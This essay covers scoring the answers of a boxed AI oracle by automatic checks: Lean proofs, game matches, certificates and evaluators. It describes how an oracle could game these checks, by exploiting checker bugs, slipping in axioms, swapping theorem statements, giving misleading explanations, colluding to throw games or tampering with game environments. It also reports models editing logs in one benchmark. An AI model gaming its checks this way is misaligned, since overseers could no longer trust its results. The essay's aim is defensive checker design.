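A mathematician might use a proof assistant for years without running into a bug that matters. An oracle that looks for whatever passes the check is more likely to find one, especially if the question is very hard. An exploit gets the same reward as a valid proof, so the oracle will choose whichever is more likely to pass. If people unknowingly ask for a proof of a false statement, an exploit is the only way to get any reward, because no valid proof exists.

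Operators can test their checker by asking the system to prove something they know to be false, such as 0 = 1. Any answer that passes reveals a fault. They should run this test only on a system that has stopped learning, because otherwise the reward would teach it to look for bugs.

When somebody finds a bug in the checker, the developers can fix it and rerun the checker on every stored proof. Valid proofs will still pass unless the fix introduces a new fault, and the operators can withdraw any theorem whose proof now fails.

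### Unfinished steps and unapproved axioms

A proof can also pass a sound kernel without proving what it should. In Lean, authors can write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof has a gap they plan to fill later. Lean accepts the file but prints a warning.

Problem statements on the Lean FRO leaderboard use `sorry` to mark where a solver's proof should go. For many of them, the page displays both a warning that the declaration uses `sorry` and the message "All goals completed!" This is harmless on the leaderboard, since the gaps are deliberate and the leaderboard checks submissions separately. But a scoring script that looked only for this message would give full reward to an empty proof.

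Axioms raise a similar problem. Lean lets an author declare a new axiom, a claim that Lean accepts without proof. An author might do this honestly, for example to use a published theorem that nobody has added to Lean's library. But an oracle could assume the theorem it was supposed to prove, and the kernel would correctly confirm that the theorem follows from the assumption.

The usual remedy is an axiom audit. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier results, and a `sorry` also appears in that list. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. The checker rejects the proof if the list contains anything other than approved axioms. The audit should run in a separate program that the oracle's answer cannot alter.

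A zero count of `sorry` rules out gaps marked with that word, but it does not rule out an extra axiom. Quartz reported a zero count in OpenAI's files for the ten results of August 2026, and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the release also listed the axioms behind each theorem, which is a better reason for confidence.

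An answer might also replace the theorem with an easier one that has the same name. The pseudonymous blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns in *Updates* that many scientists new to writing Lean with AI may not know the dangers of trusting a proof just because it compiles. The blogger's template keeps the formal statements in a separate folder and uses two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check that the finished proofs prove those statements. The leaderboard also uses Comparator. An oracle's operators should therefore keep their own copy of the question and check the answer against it.

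### Statements that mean something else

Auditing a proof cannot help if people have written down the wrong theorem. For example, the Kakeya conjecture on the leaderboard claims that any set in three-dimensional space that contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction, called a Kakeya set, must have dimension 3. In Lean, the theorem assumes `IsKakeya K` and concludes `dimH K = 3`, so its meaning depends on how somebody defined `IsKakeya`. If a mistake in the definition meant that no set could satisfy it, the theorem would be trivially true because it applied to nothing, and an oracle could earn the full reward with a few lines showing that no set satisfies the definition.

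The kernel would be right to accept that proof. The damage would come when people announced that the conjecture was true and began to build on it. To fix the error, they would have to correct the definition and ask the question again.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, assembled 68 open problems for provers to attempt. Fifty of the formal statements came from a Google collection, and Epoch AI had an AI write the other 18. These statements are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

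The Navier–Stokes solution provides a documented mismatch, though in the details of the proof and not in the main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written paper with the Lean code that was supposed to formalise it. One step of the paper concerns a smooth function $F$ with an average of zero. The operator $N$ takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and $N^{-1}$ undoes this. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give these bounds:

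$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \quad \text{(paper)}, \qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}} \quad \text{(Lean)}.$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$, and the constants $C_m$ and $K_m$ don't depend on $F$. To control $m$ derivatives of the result, the paper's bound requires $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ and the Lean bound requires $m+5$. The Lean bound is therefore weaker, and a computer has not confirmed the paper's stronger one. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure than the paper does, using a different argument, and neither bound follows easily from the other.

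The mismatch means that the Lean code is no longer a reason to trust the written paper, and Bastounis and colleagues want mathematicians to review the paper as they would any other. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hansen told reporters that he thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

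They also show how such a mismatch can arise with a much simpler theorem, that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. This is true because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a false proof that used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead, and asked it to translate it into Lean. The model wrote a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original proof was sound.

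An oracle would have the same opportunity. If it supplied a Lean proof along with an explanation in English, the checker would score only the Lean text. Nothing in the reward would encourage the explanation to be accurate, and people would be far more likely to read the explanation than the proof. The simplest precaution is to accept only the formal proof and have somebody else write the explanation. (A valid formal proof may carry messages of its own, which is a separate problem.)

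Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer can solve the general problem of translating mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent mathematicians from checking that a particular page of Lean means what they want. Oracle users are also in a better position than OpenAI's readers were, because they can accept any valid proof and don't need a faithful translation of a long argument. They only need the statement to be right, and they can spend as long as they like on it before asking the oracle.

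### Whether several checkers help

Giammona's remedy for bugs was to use several theorem provers. How well it works depends on how the scorer combines them. Suppose there are three checkers with scores $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, each either 0 or 1. If the scorer picks one at random, the expected reward in an erasure is

$$\frac{V_1 + V_2 + V_3}{3}$$

while if it requires all three to accept, the reward is

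$$V_1 V_2 V_3.$$

A valid proof that all three accept earns 1 under both rules. If the oracle has found an exploit that fools only the first checker, random choice still gives the exploit a score of 1 a third of the time. A real proof would score better, but the oracle may not have one. If it estimates that its best honest attempt has less than a one-in-three chance of being valid, it does better to submit the exploit. For a false theorem, the exploit is always its best answer, unless the penalty for failed answers is large enough that giving no answer scores better. Even at three failures in every ten thousand questions, training would reward the exploit each time it met the faulty checker, and the oracle would use it more often.

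If all three checkers have to accept, the same exploit earns nothing. The oracle would need an answer that all three wrongly accept, which is much harder to find if different people wrote the checkers independently. Running three checkers takes more compute, but checking usually takes little. The bigger drawback is that a valid proof fails if any checker wrongly rejects it or runs out of time. If each does so for 2% of valid proofs, independently of the others, about 6% of valid proofs will fail. Operators can reduce this by giving the checkers more time, and losing a valid proof is usually a smaller problem than people believing a false theorem.

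Lean and HOL Light use different languages and logical foundations, so using both as checkers would mean writing the theorem twice and having the oracle prove it twice. A more practical option is to use several independent kernels for the same language. For Lean, another group of programmers writes a second kernel from the published rules of its logic, and both kernels check the same proof term. This catches a programming mistake in one kernel, but not a flaw in the rules they share or in the program that hands the proof to both. According to noze, OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 came with a check by an independent kernel.

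Checking a proof with extra kernels does not replace the axiom audit, because if an answer adds an axiom, every kernel will accept the steps that follow from it. If all the checkers receive the same wrong statement, they will all accept a proof of the wrong theorem, whichever rule combines their scores.

Using several proof assistants can help a little here, if separate people write the theorem for each one without seeing the other versions. An oracle that exploited a mistake in one version would then score nothing unless it could also prove the others. This doesn't work if everyone misunderstands the theorem in the same way or copies the same faulty description.

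### Reviewing the statement alone

The most direct protection against a wrong statement is for people to read it. They don't need to read the proof, however long, because the kernel checks it. OpenAI's ten results fill a 249-page manuscript, but noze lists only twelve formal statements for reviewers to examine. It labels them "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had compared the statements with the intended theorems and that human experts had not yet confirmed them.

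AI can make the review faster. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the step about derivatives, it found the difference between $m+4$ and $m+5$ in under four minutes. But people who question an oracle should be careful about relying on the oracle itself, or a close copy of it, to approve the statements that decide its reward.

Reviewers have to read the definitions as well as the theorem, and they can test the definitions on simple cases. A solid ball of diameter 1 contains a segment of length 1 in every direction, so it should count as a Kakeya set, while a single line segment should not. If reviewers can prove both facts in Lean, they know that the definition applies to something but not to everything. They can also ask someone who has never seen the original theorem to translate the formal version back into ordinary language, then compare the translation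 with the original. These tests make errors less likely but don't rule them out.

The review is harder when the answer has to supply definitions. One problem on the leaderboard requires solvers to define and construct the Jacobian, an object that mathematicians attach to a curve. A solver could give that name to something worthless, so the problem also requires proofs of several properties, including one that identifies the Jacobian among all objects of its kind. The reviewers must check that these properties are strong enough, because the kernel will accept any definition that satisfies them.

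## Scoring a game-playing program by its matches

In Giammona's second entry in *Contest*, the oracle must submit a program that plays a game. People choose an opponent in advance, and the oracle earns 1 if its program wins more than half of the games or reaches a higher rating, and 0 otherwise. A computer can run the whole match unattended.

A match is a less reliable check than a proof, though. A weak program can win a short match by luck, and a program can beat the chosen opponent without being very good at the game.

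### From question to score

The oracle writes a program to play the games instead of playing them itself. If it played, it would choose hundreds of moves and see the reply to each one, whereas an oracle is supposed to give a single answer and shut down. Playing would also cost more. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models play a new strategy game directly, the paid models need between 30 and 136 calls per game, so a match of 1,000 games would take at least 30,000 calls. A finished program can play those games on an ordinary computer while the oracle is switched off.

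A full episode could run like this:

1. People write the rules into a simulator, a program that tracks the position, rejects illegal moves and declares the result. The rules also cover what happens if a player crashes or runs out of time.
2. They choose the opponent. This means an exact version of a program, with a fixed amount of computing power and time per move.
3. They fix the number of games, the order of play and the score needed to pass.
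4. The oracle writes its program into the sealed buffer.
5. The operators draw the random numbers for the match, such as the order of the cards or the starting positions. They do this last so that the oracle can't tailor its program to them.
6. The simulator runs the games, cut off from everything else, and reports a 1 or a 0.

No reader can affect any of this, so the operators can determine the score before they release the program, as they can with a proof.

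The choice of starting positions matters because, if neither program varies its moves and the game has no element of chance, a match of 1,000 games from one position repeats the same game 1,000 times. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which language models write competing programs, only one game, MIT Battlecode 2025, had this problem. In the others, the same two programs could produce different results each time.

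They also tested whether the playing order mattered. For each game, they entered two copies of the same starter program, kept the order fixed and ran 25 rounds. Each copy should win about half if neither side has an advantage. Battlecode was again the exception, with one position consistently doing better, and they fixed this by randomizing the order. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests language models on card-style games with chips, is stricter. Each pair of models plays two deals and swaps seats in between.

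### How many games it takes

Let $w$ be a program's true win rate, the share of games it would win if the match against this opponent went on forever. If no game ends in a draw and each game is independent of the others, the chance of winning more than half of $n$ games is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} w^k (1-w)^{n-k}.$$

For three programs of different strength, the formula gives these results:

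| True win rate | Passes a 100-game match | Passes a 1,000-game match |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 46% | 49% |
| 55% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A program that is slightly worse than its opponent has about a one in eight chance of winning more than half the games in a 100-game match, but it almost never wins more than half in a 1,000-game match.

An oracle that knows the opponent's code can submit a copy of it, and the middle row shows that the copy passes nearly half the time however long the match is. Raising the threshold helps. If a program needs more than 550 wins in 1,000 games, a copy passes less than 0.1% of the time, while a program with a true win rate of 60% still passes more than 99.9% of the time. A program with a true win rate of 55% has only about an even chance of passing, so people should set the threshold somewhat below the win rate they want.

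The chance of passing rises with $w$ in matches of any length, so even though luck affects the result, the oracle always does best to write the program with the highest win rate against that opponent. Luck does harm people who trust a program that passed by chance, and a learning system that receives some of its rewards for bad work.

Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, because each new program is another chance for a weak one to win its match. Proof checking doesn't have this problem, since a sound checker rejects an invalid proof every time. If 20 oracles each submit a program with a true win rate of 45%, the chance that at least one passes a 100-game match is about 94%. With 1,000 games it is about 1%. Operators can also require any program that passes to play a second match with fresh random numbers.

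Draws complicate the count. Suppose a chess program wins 30 games out of 100, draws 70 and loses none. It is clearly the better player, but it has won fewer than half its games. Scorers usually count a draw as half a point, which gives the program 65 points out of 100.

*Legal Is Not Good* reports a 200-game match between two simple programs in which one won 130, lost 64 and drew 6, a win rate of 65%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true win rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 58.2% to 71.3%. The winner is almost certainly the better program, but the match is too short to show whether it wins 60% of games or 70%. In another of the paper's matches, a program that searches ahead for good moves won all 200 games against a random player, and the interval still extends down to 98.1%.

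### Ratings

Giammona's alternative test uses Elo ratings, which began in chess. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

with a draw counted as half a point. A program rated 1,600 should therefore score about 64% against a program rated 1,500. In the other direction, a true win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of only 35 points.

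With a single opponent, the rating test is equivalent to checking for a score above 50%, since the formula gives more than one half exactly when $d$ is above zero. Ratings become useful when programs have played different opponents, because they put all the results on one scale.

A rating also depends on how it is calculated. Chess federations update ratings as results come in, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games and on how far each result can move a rating. Yang and colleagues avoided both effects by fitting all their results at once to find the ratings that made the observed wins most likely. An oracle's operators should do the same, or at least choose the method before they ask the question.

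### Beating one opponent is not the same as playing well

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the specified opponent always plays rock. A program that always plays paper wins every game and passes any threshold, even though it would lose every game to a program that always plays scissors. A program that picks each move at random with equal probability can't be beaten in the long run by any opponent, but it only breaks even against the rock player, so over 1,000 games it would almost never reach the 55% needed to pass.

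Game theorists call this kind of strength non-transitive because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper does not beat scissors. Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. If the three fixed players meet equally often, they end up with the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match for each pair, although the winner is certain.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, the leading Go program at the time. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They did not play Go well, but they tricked KataGo into serious blunders.

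The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. It was simple enough that human experts could learn it and beat such programs without a computer's help. The basic weakness remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. These results are several years old, so they do not settle whether current Go programs have the same weakness. They do show that a program can beat a superhuman one without being strong itself.

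Under Giammona's rule, an oracle could earn full reward by writing such an adversary for KataGo. The simulator would correctly return a 1, since the program beat the specified opponent. The program is an excellent answer if people wanted to find KataGo's faults, but if they wanted the best Go player in the world, they asked the wrong question, as mathematicians do when they request a proof of a badly written theorem.

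### Groups of opponents

Giammona allowed for a group of opponents instead of one. In rock-paper-scissors, the group could contain one program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Against them, the program that always plays paper wins one match, loses one and draws one, so it no longer passes.

But an oracle can still do well without writing a sound player, because matches against a group remove only the weaknesses that its members can exploit. The oracle's program could start with a random move and then always play whatever beats the opponent's previous move. After the first game, it wins every time against all three. An outsider can beat it just as reliably by predicting its next move. If the outsider has just played rock, for example, the program will play paper, so the outsider plays scissors.

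Whether a program passes also depends on how operators combine its match results. Suppose a program wins 100% of its games against one opponent and 40% against each of two others. Its average is 60%, so it passes, even though it loses to two of the three opponents. If it has to beat every opponent separately, it fails. The stricter rule needs longer matches, because each match is another chance to fail through bad luck. A program with a true win rate of 55% against each of five opponents beats all five only about 36% of the time if each match has 100 games. With 1,000 games per match, it beats all five more than 99% of the time.

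There is some evidence that training against varied opponents makes programs more robust. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash their rivals until only one is left running. In every round, the new warrior trained against all the earlier ones. Over time the warriors became generally robust, and separate runs produced similar behaviour. This is encouraging for Giammona's idea, but it comes from a single game, and a warrior that is robust against evolved warriors and other known programs could still lose to an attack that nobody has tried.

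An oracle's operators could add opponents in the same way, by putting each episode's winning program into the group that the next oracle's program has to beat. They could also keep some opponents secret, so that the oracle cannot design its program to exploit their particular faults.

Filling the group with programs by other copies of the same oracle would be risky. Another entrant in *Contest* suggested that two isolated oracles play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The entrant doubted that they would cooperate and wanted to find out. If copies of an oracle cooperate, one could write a program that recognises a certain opening and then loses on purpose. *GENSTRAT* limits this kind of coordination by giving the models no memory of earlier deals and not telling them who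 they are playing.

### Suites of games

Giammona proposed a suite of games to get a program with broader skills. The oracle's program would have to beat the best existing program at every game in the suite, and the scorer could check all the games or pick one at random. Giammona thought such programs might indirectly reveal principles of general competence.

As with proof checkers, checking one game chosen at random is a weaker test than checking every game, and a program that can win nine games out of ten would usually pass it. Checking every game is better for a final test, but random choice saves time and gives a learning system some credit for partial progress.

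Even then, the program may not be general. An oracle could write ten specialist programs and a few lines of code to select the right one for each game. This would pass, but people would learn little from it about what good play in different games has in common. The operators could prevent this by choosing the games after the program is in the buffer. The program would then have to read the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out how to play it.

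*GENSTRAT* shows how operators might choose varied games, although its language models play the games directly instead of writing programs. It places 2,000 games in a space defined by six measures of complexity, then builds a set of 50 by repeatedly adding the game farthest from those already chosen. This avoids the many near-copies of the same game that a random selection might include. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 20,000 pairs of deals. The newest three played across all 50 games, but their ratings are less certain because each had met only three to five other models.

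### From self-play to models that write players

Giammona compared his proposal to deep reinforcement learning, which also needs a simulator that can run many games quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without using human games. It produced a neural network, whose numbers are hard for people to interpret. A language model can instead write a player in ordinary code, which people can read and change.

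*CodeClash* comes close to what Giammona described. Yang and colleagues had eight language models write programs for six games, among them poker, Core War and the tank battle RoboCode. A tournament between two models lasts 15 rounds, and each round has two phases:

1. Each model gets up to 30 turns to edit its program. It can read the game's documentation, study the logs of earlier rounds and run test games.
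2. The two programs play each other, normally 1,000 times, and the one with more wins takes the round. A program that fails to run loses automatically.

Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an overall rating of 1,389, followed by GPT-5 with 1,360 and o3 with 1,343. Qwen3 Coder was last with 952. By the Elo formula, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should win about 93% of its tournaments against Qwen3 Coder.

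Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall and led in three games, but it came fourth in poker, where GPT-5 was well ahead. o3 was the strongest at Halite, a game about capturing territory. If a model had to come first in every game to score, all eight would have scored zero.

The choice of opponent changed the results even more. Yang and colleagues also had models climb a ladder of programs by human authors, starting with the weakest. A model could revise its program over seven rounds against each opponent, and it had to win the last round to move up. The ladder score is the rank of the highest opponent that the model beat in its best run, so a larger number is better. For four models, the researchers give both the rating against other models and the ladder score:

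| Model | Core War rating | Core War ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,641 | 205 | 1,423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1,199 | 201 | 1,293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,043 | 233 | 1,044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1,092 | 57 |

The ladder rankings of these four models don't clearly match the main leaderboard, though Yang and colleagues describe the two as broadly consistent. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models in the main contest but climbed higher than the other three on both ladders, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well against other models and poorly against the human-written programs. Luck may explain part of this, since one bad round can end a climb and the score counts only the best of five runs. Still, the results suggest that operators could get a very different ranking by changing the opponents.

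Whether an oracle earns a 1 or a 0 also depends on which human program people choose for it to beat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one human expert's program, which the *CodeClash* abstract presents as a stark limitation. On the ladders, however, GPT-5 mini got past all but the top four human programs in Core War and all but the top one in RobotRumble.

In another experiment, three models could read the code their opponent had used in the previous round, but this did not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at the opponent's code in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than before. GPT-5 looked in only 12.8% and won 7.8 percentage points more. These models were apparently poor at finding weaknesses in a rival's code. A more capable oracle might be much better at it, so the result does not justify revealing every opponent.

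An oracle would also face a harder task than the models in *CodeClash*, because it submits one program and never sees logs from an earlier round. It would have to test the program beforehand on its own copy of the simulator. The models often skipped such testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one round in five. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may test more often.

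When more than two programs play at once, half the points is the wrong threshold, because a program can be clearly the best and still fall far short of it. In Core War tournaments, the winner took 78.0% of the points on average with two players but 28.6% with six, where an equal share would be about 17%.

A more recent project, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), sets language models against the strongest specialist programs. It reports results for algorithms that combine a search through possible moves with rules of thumb for judging a position. These scored between 4.7% and 6.7% against the chess program Stockfish, no more than 1.1% against the checkers program Kingsrow, and up to 40.6% against the Othello program Egaroucid. All these figures are below one half, so Giammona's rule would give no reward in any of the three games.

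A learning system would learn nothing from those zeros, because 40% in Othello scores the same as 1% in checkers. A ladder of opponents would reward partial progress. The operators could start with weak opponents and replace them with stronger ones as the programs improve, or reward the oracle according to the strongest opponent that its program beats.

### Keeping the program inside the game

Language models have sometimes won games by interfering with the game environment instead of playing better. The incentive to do so is strongest when the opponent is too strong to beat fairly. Checkers, for example, is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no program can fairly score more than half against a perfect opponent. Asking for a higher score is like asking for a proof of a false theorem, because a program can earn the reward only through a fault in the match scoring or the proof checker.

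The operators should run the two players and the simulator in separate containers (closed-off software environments) so that they cannot interfere with one another. The oracle's program receives the current position and returns a move in a short, fixed format. It has no access to the network, the opponent's memory or the score record. The simulator decides which moves are legal and keeps the time. Each player also needs its own fixed share of the processor and memory, because a program could otherwise win by slowing its opponent until it ran out of time.

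*CodeClash* has some of this separation. The models edit their programs in one set of containers, and the system copies the programs into another for the match, then copies the logs back. Yang and colleagues found that some models edited these logs, which cannot change the result of a finished match. However, both programs run in the same arena container. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but an oracle's operators would be wise to run each program in its own container.

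In Core War, programs called warriors try to destroy each other's code in the memory of a simulated computer. A classic warrior called Dwarf has only four instructions, and it wins by overwriting every fourth memory cell with an instruction that kills any program that runs it. A warrior may destroy anything in the simulated memory but must have no way to reach the real machine that runs the simulation. People need to define this boundary clearly to tell a clever move from an escape.

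Isolation also protects the score from accidents. *Legal Is Not Good* reports discarding a batch of matches, partly because accounts with two AI providers ran out of credit halfway through. A player that depends on an outside service can lose for reasons unrelated to its moves. The operators should therefore require a program that runs entirely inside its container. They should also test the system before they use it, including by checking that a program that resigns on its first move never passes.

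## Other answers a machine can check

One commenter in *Contest* said that a counterfactual oracle could solve any optimisation or decision problem whose answers a computer can evaluate, and gave protein folding, logical formulas and formal proofs as examples. These checks are not equally conclusive. An assignment that makes a formula true proves that the formula can be satisfied, just as a valid formal proof establishes a theorem. But a low computed energy for a folded protein may only reflect an inaccurate method of computing it.

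### Certificates

Suppose people ask the oracle for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. It answers 83 and 97, and the checker multiplies them. (Without "greater than 1", 1 and 8,051 would also pass.) Researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number in 2020, but multiplying its two factors takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Logical formulas work the same way. In the formula below, each of the letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ stands for a claim that is either true or false, ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not":

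$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c) \land (b \lor \lnot c)$$

A satisfying assignment sets each letter to "true" or "false" so that every bracket contains at least one true part. Suppose the oracle answers that $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false. The first and last brackets hold because $b$ is true, the second because $a$ is false, and the third because $c$ is false, so the answer passes. If the oracle had answered that $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ is false, the first three brackets would hold but the last would fail.

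Three letters allow only eight assignments, so a person could try them all. With 300 letters there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$, but the checker still needs only one pass through the formula to test an assignment.

Computer scientists call data of this kind a certificate. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The best-known example is "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?", because a program can translate any other problem in NP into this one. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI says its model has disproved, concerns how long it must take to find a satisfying assignment, and checking one is quick whether or not the hypothesis is true.

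A "no" answer may not have a short certificate. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ red or blue so that no three numbers with $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$ share a colour. A suitable colouring exists for $n = 7{,}824$ and fits into less than a kilobyte. None exists for $n = 7{,}825$, and their proof of this took up 200 terabytes. An oracle that is rewarded only for satisfying assignments gets nothing for correctly reporting that none exists. If it stays silent, people can't tell whether the formula has no solution or the oracle failed to find one.

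One entry in *Contest* was meant to make money by recovering a forgotten bitcoin wallet password. The oracle would receive the wallet's address, and a program would enter the oracle's guess without anyone reading it. Another participant asked why people couldn't just try every password on a list. A random password of 12 keyboard characters has about $5 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities, which is too many to try. The check is as reliable as multiplication, but it doesn't confirm that the person asking owns the wallet.

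### Short programs that reproduce a string

Another entrant wanted the oracle to compress data. People give it a string, and it must write a program that prints the same string. A program that prints anything else earns a large negative reward, and one that works earns a reward inversely proportional to its length. The oracle can always safely answer with a program that contains the whole string and prints it, so the penalty doesn't push it towards silence.

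Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, set language models this task. In their worked example, the string is a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which takes 592 bits to store number by number. A short program can exploit the regular parts:

| Step in the program | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Write out the irregular opening | 181 |
| Count up from 110 in steps of 3 | 24 |
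| Count up from 156 in steps of 1 | 21 |
| Count up from 182 in steps of 5 | 24 |
| Repeat seven numbers from the opening | 23 |
| Join the parts in order | 47 |
| Total | 320 |

The common compression program gzip shrinks this sequence to 592 bits at best. A language model's predictions reduce it to 416 bits, not counting the size of the model, which people would need to recover the numbers.

Yoran and colleagues say that nobody can game this score, because a wrong program never counts as a right one, but this holds only if the program has no other source for the string. If the operators leave a copy on the checker's disk, a one-line program that opens the file will pass. The operators also have to choose the programming language before the string, since a language with a special command for printing that string would make any score meaningless.

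Under these conditions, a short program is strong evidence of a real pattern. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, and the chance that a random string can be shortened by 272 bits is negligible.

The check cannot show that a program is the shortest possible. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. No program can compute this number for every string. To confirm it, a checker would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Each program that passes the check gives an upper limit on the complexity, and a shorter program that passes lowers that limit.

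### Search against an automatic evaluator

Many problems in mathematics have this form, in which an answer must meet constraints exactly and make some number as large or small as possible. One example is to draw lines between as many pairs of 50 points as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The checker looks for forbidden loops and counts the lines. The best possible answer has 175 lines.

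Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced a Google DeepMind system for problems like these. It works in rounds:

1. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score.
2. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far.
3. The evaluator scores the new versions.
4. The best ones become the starting material for the next round.

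Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had used this method to find a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49.

In a later, larger trial, reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran the system on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. They usually asked it for a program that searches for an answer within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, rather than one that builds the answer directly, and they scored each program by the best object it found. One slow call to a language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates. On one of the easier problems, the model calls needed to beat the published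 record cost only a few dollars.

Researchers also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that solve a problem at every size $n$. The evaluator can test only a limited number of sizes, so a perfect score does not prove that a program always works. For one such problem, about Kakeya sets in finite number systems, a second AI system wrote a proof that AlphaEvolve's construction was correct. AlphaProof then turned this into a Lean proof, so the construction could be checked exactly instead of on a sample of cases.

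*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve to fit as many ones as possible into grids of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden block. For example, in a 3-by-3 grid where no two rows may have ones in the same two columns, the rows 110, 011 and 101 hold six ones, which is the most possible. A larger grid with no forbidden block proves that at least that many ones can fit in a grid of its size, though more might be possible.

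Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator strongly influences the results. One problem where this matters is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, which the AI researcher Jason Wei mentions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The evaluator must confirm that no two small hexagons overlap, but because computers round numbers, it might allow overlaps of less than a billionth. A search for ever smaller outer hexagons will then favor packings with overlaps just under that limit, so a record that wins by less than a billionth may not be a valid packing. Operators can avoid this by repeating the final check with exact arithmetic.

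Writing the evaluator can take much longer than running it. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) follows experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Preparation time probably depends on how settled the question is, since many well-known problems come with a precise formulation and a record to beat.

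AlphaEvolve receives thousands of scores while it works on a problem. Its results therefore show how much a search can find with automated scoring, but not how well an oracle would do with a single attempt.

### Predictions about mice and training runs

In Miller's entry about the 100 mice, the oracle submits a program that estimates each survival time from a plain-language description, and the program's score depends on its accuracy and brevity. Miller rewarded brevity so that the oracle couldn't submit a copy of itself. A copy might predict well, but people would then be running an oracle outside its box.

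Preferring shorter programs has a drawback if the oracle has already seen the results. A survival time of up to 1,024 days takes 10 bits to write down, so a table of all 100 times takes 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. A program that looks up the answers in this table would be perfectly accurate and shorter than almost any genuine model of cancer, but it would be useless for predicting how long the next mouse will survive.

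The principle behind the compression entry, known as minimum description length, suggests a better balance. Let the program $p$ give a probability to each possible survival time instead of a single estimate. Its total cost is then

$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{100} \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i}$$

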